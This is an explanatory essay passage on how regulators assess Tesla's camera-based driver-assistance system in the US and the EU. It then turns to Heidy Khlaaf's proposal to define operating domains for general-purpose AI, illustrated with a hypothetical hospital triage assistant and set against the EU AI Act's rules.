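NHTSA lists 15 public statements and videos and asks Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed this would have little reason to take over in fog before the system alerted them.

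In one of the statements, Tesla effectively uses mileage as evidence of coverage. It wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. The mileage figure may well be correct, but the conclusion also requires that Tesla's triggers select the rare scenes, that the network learns from them, and that the cameras can see what is happening. The nine crashes involved conditions that NHTSA calls relatively common.

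More training data may not overcome a sensor's limits. If low sun washes out the part of the image that contains a stopped car, training on more clips of glare cannot restore it, although the network could learn to slow down. NHTSA is also asking for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Even a complete inventory of the training data might not reveal such a limit.

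Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026, and failing to respond could bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. As of early December, no reply appears to be public, and there is no sign of a recall over this alleged defect. Tesla may have replied confidentially, since the rules let companies request confidential treatment for business information. In that case, NHTSA could know much more about FSD's limits than the people who drive with it.

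### The European rules for driver assistance

RDW approved FSD for use in the Netherlands in April 2026 under two sets of rules. One of them, UN Regulation No. 171, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer must declare the system's boundaries, the conditions in which it is designed to assist. These boundaries serve much the same purpose as an ODD. The system must aim to detect when it reaches a boundary and inform the driver, and it must monitor whether the driver is paying attention. The approval authority reviews the manufacturer's documentation, tests the vehicle on tracks and public roads, and receives reports on the system's operation after release.

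FSD goes beyond what this regulation covers, notably by allowing hands-free driving in cities and on rural roads. For such cases, Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 allows an exemption for new technology. The manufacturer must explain why the technology conflicts with existing rules and present test results showing at least an equivalent level of safety. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country, which other member states may accept. The European Commission must authorise any approval for the whole EU, after a vote by the member states.

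If the Commission gives that authorisation, it must immediately begin adapting the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171, as noted in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels. A decision about one company's system would therefore affect what other carmakers are allowed to sell.

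RDW stresses that FSD is not self-driving. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and sensors check the driver's eyes and hands. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily loses access to the system. RDW also warns that European and American cars run different software, so the two versions of FSD are not comparable. This is a fair reason not to apply NHTSA's findings directly to European cars. It also means the billions of miles Tesla reports from elsewhere can't simply count as evidence for the European version.

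### What RDW tested

RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months. It carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing, according to its June 2026 explanation. It tested the system on tracks and public roads, in busy urban traffic, on many types of road and in varied weather, some of it extreme. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe.

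Most of those kilometres cannot have come from the 3,000 hours. At a realistic average of 60 km/h, 3,000 hours of driving would cover 180,000 kilometres, a tenth of the total. The rest presumably came from Tesla's test vehicles. RDW reports that it checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its own data experts reviewed the statistical analysis.

RDW compared these test vehicles with recent Tesla models that did not have FSD. These cars are a sensible comparison because both groups have similar brakes and crash-avoidance technology. Differences between the drivers matter at least as much, but the published explanation doesn't describe how RDW adjusted for them.

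If 1.8 million kilometres passed without a particular kind of event, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be one per 600,000 kilometres. RDW added in June that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That would lower the bound to one per 8 million kilometres. If 1% of that driving was in fog, the bound for driving in fog would be one per 80,000 kilometres. If fatal crashes normally occur once per 200 million kilometres, RDW would need about 600 million kilometres without one, 25 times the Dutch total, to show that FSD is no worse.

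These figures describe the system and the driver together. A kilometre in which the driver braked for a cyclist that FSD had missed still counts as incident-free. This is the right measure for approving driver assistance if customers are as attentive as the drivers in the tests. It would greatly overstate the safety of the same software in a car with no driver.

RDW has temporarily required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. Frequent reports are valuable because Tesla regularly changes the software, and RDW can investigate further or impose measures. But a monthly total would not reveal a problem with fog unless Tesla also recorded the visibility.

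RDW does not mention training data in either of its public explanations. It describes data about how the cars drove, which it used to assess FSD's behaviour. RDW might have examined the training data in confidence, since it says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval. No public record shows that it did, or that Tesla could have linked the training data to European road conditions.

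### ETSC's questions and the Reuters investigation

In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, dated April 16, 2026, ETSC put nine questions to RDW about the evidence behind the approval. The public debate was six days old, which would have been too soon for road statistics. Two of the questions directly concern the operating domain. ETSC asked whether RDW had explicitly tested FSD at night, and how it had verified equivalent safety across member states with different roads and traffic. Others concern the accuracy of driver monitoring, over-reliance after weeks or months of use, and whether RDW knew of the NHTSA investigations.

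RDW's June explanation answers some of this. It describes the monitoring after release and gives the amount of testing, but provides no results for night driving or individual countries. Regulators also appear to have tried FSD outside the Netherlands. *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a Danish official praised its performance in Copenhagen's rush hour and that a Dutch regulator said it had handled the Arc de Triomphe in Paris well. Such drives can show that the system copes with difficult traffic, but they are too few to show how often it fails.

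ETSC also disputes that FSD makes roads safer. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that independent research has found no benefit from such systems beyond what the crash-avoidance technology already required by EU law provides. RDW's wording has become more cautious. Its first explanation called FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly, while the June version calls it "at least as safe".

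In June, Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had given Swedish and Dutch officials figures that independent researchers described as misleading marketing. RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Both could be partly right, because the Norwegian roads authority told Reuters that the data it received from RDW differed from the data on Tesla's website, which make the cars look safer.

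A longer Reuters investigation followed in October and was reprinted in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Seven traffic-safety researchers examined a European study that Tesla had sent to regulators. The study covered too few FSD miles (tens or hundreds of thousands) to compare crash rates, so Tesla compared other behaviour, including honking, indicator use, hard braking and hard cornering. A system that always indicates would score well on indicator use even if it often failed to detect cyclists. The researchers considered hard braking a better proxy than honking or indicator use, but its relation to crashes isn't well established either.

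In that study, Tesla's professional engineering drivers used FSD, while ordinary owners drove the comparison cars. If professionals brake hard a third less often than owners in any car, FSD would appear to reduce hard braking by a third even if it had no effect. A fairer test would have the same drivers cover the same routes with and without FSD, which would also balance the weather and road types.

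The study covers less distance than the 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) that RDW cites, so its faults don't automatically apply to RDW's analysis. However, the emails Reuters obtained raise doubts about RDW's review. Tesla repeatedly tried to make the examination less intensive and partly succeeded in influencing its methods. It also objected to a €365,000 bill, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). Five experts on regulation were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine during an assessment and doesn't compromise its independence.

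Some contact is unavoidable, because Tesla knows the system best and holds most of the data. RDW could most easily answer the criticism by publishing the test protocol and the results by condition. Instead, regulators in six countries told Reuters that they could not release data on FSD's tests or performance because of trade secrets (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*).

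### The vote on EU-wide approval

EU approval of Tesla's system needs votes from 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27, representing 65% of the EU's population, according to Electrek. Italy's endorsement in November brought Tesla's total to 12 countries, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The member states' committee on motor vehicles may vote on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). It has discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and the December meeting has moved twice, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026).

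Other countries' regulators are relying heavily on the Dutch research, so its lack of detail matters more. An official in Finland or Greece would want to know how FSD performs on snow or on narrow mountain roads, which a single overall result doesn't show. Local differences seem to matter. A Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits, according to a September Claims Journal headline.

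Tesla has accepted some changes, including renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin by which the system can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). In a 50 km/h zone, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 km/h. RDW could assess this restriction without knowing about the training data, but the restriction works only if the car reads the speed limit correctly. The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

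ETSC also objects to the procedure. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warns that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. In its letter to ministers, ETSC asked why their countries should adopt a system that US authorities are still investigating. The European software differs, so Tesla's answers to NHTSA might not apply to it exactly. But both versions rely on cameras, so regulators could reasonably ask Tesla for the same fog and glare figures for the European version.

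### From inspecting components to watching behaviour

RDW's approach resembles a wider change in European vehicle regulation. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) studies Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. These rules don't apply to FSD, which has a driver, but they too address the problem that an authority cannot fully verify in a laboratory how a learned system will behave on real roads.

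Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, starts from three kinds of opacity described by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. A company may keep an algorithm secret, outsiders may lack the skills to understand it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth, which arises when a system interacts with an open physical environment. Even an engineer who understood every part of a driving network could not fully predict how it would interact with other drivers at a busy junction.

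The regulation responds in three ways. It limits automated driving to an ODD. It uses scenarios to test how the whole vehicle behaves, whereas older rules focused on how particular components work. A brake test can measure a part with a known function, but no single part of an end-to-end network is responsible for yielding to cyclists. The regulation also relies more on road tests and on monitoring after the product goes on sale. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology while the public takes part in the experiment.

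FSD fits the second and third of these changes well, since RDW tested behaviour and then required monthly reports. It fits the first less well, because the supervising driver takes over much of the protective role of the ODD. The warning system is therefore especially important. If the cameras fail in low sun and the car gives no alert, both the ODD boundary and the driver may fail to provide the intended protection.

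Testing behaviour is a reasonable way to assess a network that nobody can inspect, and would have been necessary even with perfect training records. Eriksson's objection is strongest for people outside the car. A Tesla owner can decide whether to use FSD, but a cyclist on the same street has no choice and cannot see the test results, which are currently secret.

### What the regulators could learn without the training data

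| Question | NHTSA, after release | RDW, before and after approval |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system behave in poor visibility? | Nine crashes in detail, plus any measurements Tesla supplies | Its own tests, with no published results by condition |
| How often does it fail? | A rate for FSD overall if Tesla supplies the mileage, but not for fog or glare | Results from 1.8 million kilometres, then monthly reports |
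| Which failures has nobody anticipated? | Those that caused a crash that someone reported | Those that occurred in tests or appear in the reports |
| Do the training data include the condition? | Counts for the visibility failsafe, if Tesla supplies them | Nothing on the public record |
| What can it do about a problem? | Seek a recall | Impose measures on Tesla, including limits on use |

NHTSA learned about specific failures that Tesla's tests had not prevented, but only after people had crashed. Because RDW ran tests, it could choose the conditions and repeat them, though it could find only problems that arose in the situations it tried. The two kinds of evidence would be more useful together. For example, RDW could recreate the circumstances of the nine American crashes with the European software and publish the results.

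Traceable training data would mainly help regulators find the cause of a failure. If FSD misses a stopped car in airborne dust, the training set may contain hardly any clips of dust, the network may have failed to learn from thousands of them, or the cameras may be unable to see the car. Tesla could collect more clips in the first case, but would have to change the training in the second and perhaps add a sensor or restrict the use of FSD in the third. Without records of the training data, a regulator can establish that FSD failed but has to rely on Tesla to explain why and to judge whether an update will fix it.

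Outside researchers cannot check whether the US or Dutch regulator has asked for enough evidence, because public access to it is poor. Tesla redacted the explanations in its reports on two fatal US crashes in which cars had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). The Dutch file is also sealed.

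Neither body of evidence would be enough for driverless operation. A regulator would first need a record of every time a driver took over, including the visibility and road conditions, and an estimate of what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Tesla could produce these estimates by replaying the takeovers in a closed-loop simulator, if it could show that the simulator reproduces fog and glare as the cameras capture them.

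## Heidy Khlaaf's proposal to define operating domains for general-purpose AI

Even the most broadly trained driving system has only one task, whereas a general-purpose language model can draft a contract, write software and discuss a patient's chest pain. Its developer may not know in advance which of these a customer will want. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that assessing the risk of such a model requires first defining where and how people will use it, and proposed borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving.

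Khlaaf wrote the proposal at Trail of Bits, a security company. A week later the company launched a practice that assesses AI systems, announced in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), so it had a commercial interest in the idea.

### Why a general model needs a stated use

The argument has five steps:

1. Safety concerns harm, and a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone. For example, a car has to move into the correct lane before a turn. It needs a separate safety rule so that it doesn't force other road users to brake or swerve sharply.
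2. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Both depend on the use. An invented number is harmless in a short story but could kill someone if it is a drug dose.
3. Most audits of algorithms examine general properties and ignore the context. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that assessing all of its risks is intractable.
4. Aviation authorities don't attempt anything similar. They certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle.
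5. The developer should therefore define an operating domain, and assess the risks separately for each intended application.

The third step is the most open to challenge. General tests are still useful, because a model that often invents facts will cause trouble in almost any application. But a good average score doesn't show that the model is safe in a particular use, just as Waymo's 200 million miles provide little evidence about a rare road condition.

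Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply the argument to military AI. They repeat that safety depends on context, but leave out the list of ODD attributes. They add that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable, and that developers should only measure it. (Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.)

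They also write that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. If this were true, we could find the limits of the operating domain by listing what the data contains. Zheng's driving experiments suggest that the claim is too strong, since a model trained on enough data handled combinations that were not in that data.

### The attributes in Khlaaf's operating domain

Khlaaf divides the domain into five categories. The last column shows the entries for one of the paper's examples, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data don't adequately represent some groups of patients.

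| Category | Some of the listed attributes | Skin-cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Human health, law, finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the model uses, human supervisors | End user |
| Vector (the part of the system involved) | Training data, source code, user interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race | Race |
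| Assets | Data, money, computing power, staff | Data |

Assessors go through the categories, consider how they interact and record each hazard. In the example, the classifier is more likely to miss cancer in patients who aren't white. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning that the harm is probable and would be critical. The developer then reduces the risk and rates it again until no unacceptable risk remains.

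The method doesn't supply the evidence its ratings need. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to future research because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. For the same reason, she wants formal checks to extend to data lineage, which is close to what driving engineers need to trace training data to an operating domain.

The categories are better suited to finding hazards than to setting limits. "Race" and "assets" mostly describe who or what could be harmed, rather than a condition like fog, which a car's sensors can sometimes detect. The list has no attribute for the length of a conversation or the kind of answer the model may give, and "human health" includes both diet advice and emergency care. Within one application, the user roles, protected characteristics and assets already form 2,128 combinations (16 × 19 × 7). An assessor could check them all without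 noticing that the model underestimates the pain of patients who play it down. Khlaaf does encourage organisations to add more detailed attributes.

### A language model for hospital triage

Triage is the step at which a nurse decides how urgently each arriving patient needs care. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on records of 200,000 past visits to one hospital, and offers it as a triage assistant. Khlaaf doesn't work through this case, but its operating domain could look like this:

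| Attribute | Stated limit | What the hospital's records could support | What they could not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Trained triage nurses | Notes written in the nurses' usual style | Descriptions typed by patients |
| Patients | Adults | Counts by age, sex and complaint | Groups that rarely visit this hospital |
| Languages | English and Polish | Common complaints in both languages | Rare emergencies in Polish |
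| Inputs | Symptoms, age, pulse, temperature and blood pressure | Past visits with the same information | Symptoms that nobody wrote down |
| Decisions | One of five urgency levels, with no diagnosis or treatment | The level each nurse chose | Whether that level was right |
| Supervision | The nurse makes the final decision | Nothing | How often a nurse notices a bad suggestion |

An engineer can make something like the older coverage argument from the hospital's records, by counting the visits by elderly patients with chest pain and tracing each count back to the records. The engineer can't do this for the pretraining data if the developer of the original model has published no inventory. The pretraining data may still help, since the model could recognise a rare tropical disease from medical texts even if no patient at this hospital has ever had it. The developer would have to demonstrate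 this with test cases.

The labels have the same weakness as recordings of human driving. If nurses have tended to underestimate heart attacks in women, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. The developer could instead label each patient by what happened afterwards, such as a transfer to intensive care. However, a patient who recovered because doctors acted quickly would then look like someone who had never been in danger.

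The description of supervision should specify the nurse's role, since "a nurse is involved" is too vague. Khlaaf lists nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting the system, slowing it down and taking responsibility for the result. If the nurse is supposed to correct mistakes, the hospital should test nurses and the model together under the usual time pressure, with some deliberately wrong suggestions. When the waiting room is full, a nurse may accept a low urgency level that they would question on a quiet day.

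### Intended purpose, usage policies and capability thresholds

The EU's AI Act comes closest to Khlaaf's proposal. According to the law firm Freshfields, it classifies a system partly by its "intended purpose", which includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider writes this description itself, as a company does with an ODD.

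Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and the European Commission confirms that a system for a listed use counts as high-risk. A supervising nurse wouldn't change this, because the Commission's draft guidelines make human oversight a requirement for high-risk systems and don't exempt a system for having it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. By contrast, a supervising driver takes Tesla's system out of the rules for fully automated vehicles.

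These rules are not yet fully in force. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that a 2026 regulation postponed the requirements for the uses in Annex III. The whole Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The Act treats the underlying general-purpose model separately, according to its capabilities. Secure Privacy notes that an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose system for an Annex III use becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. A hospital that turned an ordinary chatbot into a triage tool could then have to show under Article 10 that the training data suit its patients, without access to those data. The public summary of training content wouldn't help much, because it lists sources rather than medical conditions.

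Developers also limit use through policies that tell customers what they may not do with a model. A policy might forbid medical decisions unless a professional reviews them. Such a rule is quick to write and can apply to thousands of customers. But a developer that sees only the text sent to its servers cannot easily tell whether a professional reviewed the answer. If customers run the model on their own computers, the developer may not see even that text.

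The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, do not let a developer avoid high-risk status merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, according to the law firm Freshfields. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, adds that a provider must state the system's purpose consistently across all its materials, and that the provider of a multi-purpose system must describe its uses. NHTSA's questions about Tesla's public statements concern a similar inconsistency.

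Under a frontier safety framework, by contrast, a company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if tests indicate that a model has it. At least 12 companies had such frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Khlaaf and Myers West object that these frameworks make claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without numerical thresholds or clear definitions. They also want evidence about specific uses. The triage example supports this second point, because a model could pass every weapons test and still fail to recognise sepsis in an elderly patient.

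But an operating domain restrains only people who respect it or whom the software can stop. Someone who steals a model, or lies about why they are asking a question, is already outside the domain, and the triage assistant may still have most of the original model's abilities. A capability threshold gives the developer a better tool against such deliberate misuse, though the hospital still needs the domain to guard against ordinary mistakes.

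### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Engineers broadly agree on the main attributes of an ODD for driving, but text tasks have no comparable list. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning the use of AI agents, proposes seven areas of risk but calls the grouping "not an endorsed taxonomy". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* still lists defining a system's purpose as a research priority.

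Text also has fewer natural boundaries. A car leaving Phoenix has to cross the edge of a map, but a nurse can switch from asking about urgency to asking about a drug dose in one sentence. Software that checks for a change of subject could miss the switch because the two questions may look much alike. An epidemic can also bring a hospital symptoms it has rarely seen, much as heavy rain can flood a street inside Waymo's service area.

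A car that reaches the limit of its domain can usually slow down and stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. The triage assistant can stop by giving no suggestion and leaving the decision to the nurse. This works if the hospital has kept enough trained nurses, but if it has cut their number because the assistant saves time, patients may wait longer whenever the assistant stops. Some of those patients will be the unusual cases that need attention most. A public chatbot has no nurse to take over, and a person it refuses may do nothing or get worse advice elsewhere.

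The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that established safety practices are difficult to transfer to general-purpose AI, and that methods for quantifying its risks are very new. It said safety cases would likely be easier to make for systems with limited capabilities. Restricting how a capable model is used also helps somewhat, because the assessor has fewer situations to consider, but only if the restriction holds in practice.

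### What a hospital could borrow from driving

The hospital can enforce much of its operating domain at run time by replacing the chat window with a form. Software can reject a patient under 18, detect an unsupported language and require a blood pressure reading. It can also restrict the output to the five urgency levels, so a question about a drug dose gets no answer. These checks don't require knowledge of the training data. They would miss a patient who describes crushing chest pain as indigestion, because every field on the form would look normal.

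The need for evidence about each condition also carries over from driving to general-purpose AI, as does the cost of gathering it. As an example of a numerical threshold, Khlaaf and Myers West give the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems. The lowest level allows the system to fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it has to act, and the highest allows it to fail in 0.001% to 0.01%.

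Suppose 2% of the hospital's 200,000 past patients needed immediate care, and 1% of those spoke Polish. The hospital would need about 300 test cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of such emergencies. It has 4,000 cases overall, but only 40 in Polish. Even if the assistant handled all 40 correctly, its true miss rate in Polish could be as high as about 7%. Collecting 300 Polish cases would take around 1.5 million visits at the same rates, so the hospital would have to share data with other hospitals or remove Polish from the domain.

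Translating English records would supply more cases, but the patients in them would still describe their symptoms as English speakers do, only in Polish. NVIDIA's generated snow had a similar problem, because the cars still moved as if the road were dry.

In some ways, monitoring after release is easier in a hospital than on the road. Staff often learn within days whether a patient was seriously ill, and they can record every time a nurse overrules the assistant. They should break these results down by language, age and complaint. They would also need to follow up patients who went home, because anyone who later collapses may be taken to a different hospital.

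Monitoring results apply only to the model version that was monitored, as Waymo found with school buses. A hospital that uses a model over the internet may not notice when the developer replaces it, so the contract should lock the version and give the hospital time to repeat its tests before any change.
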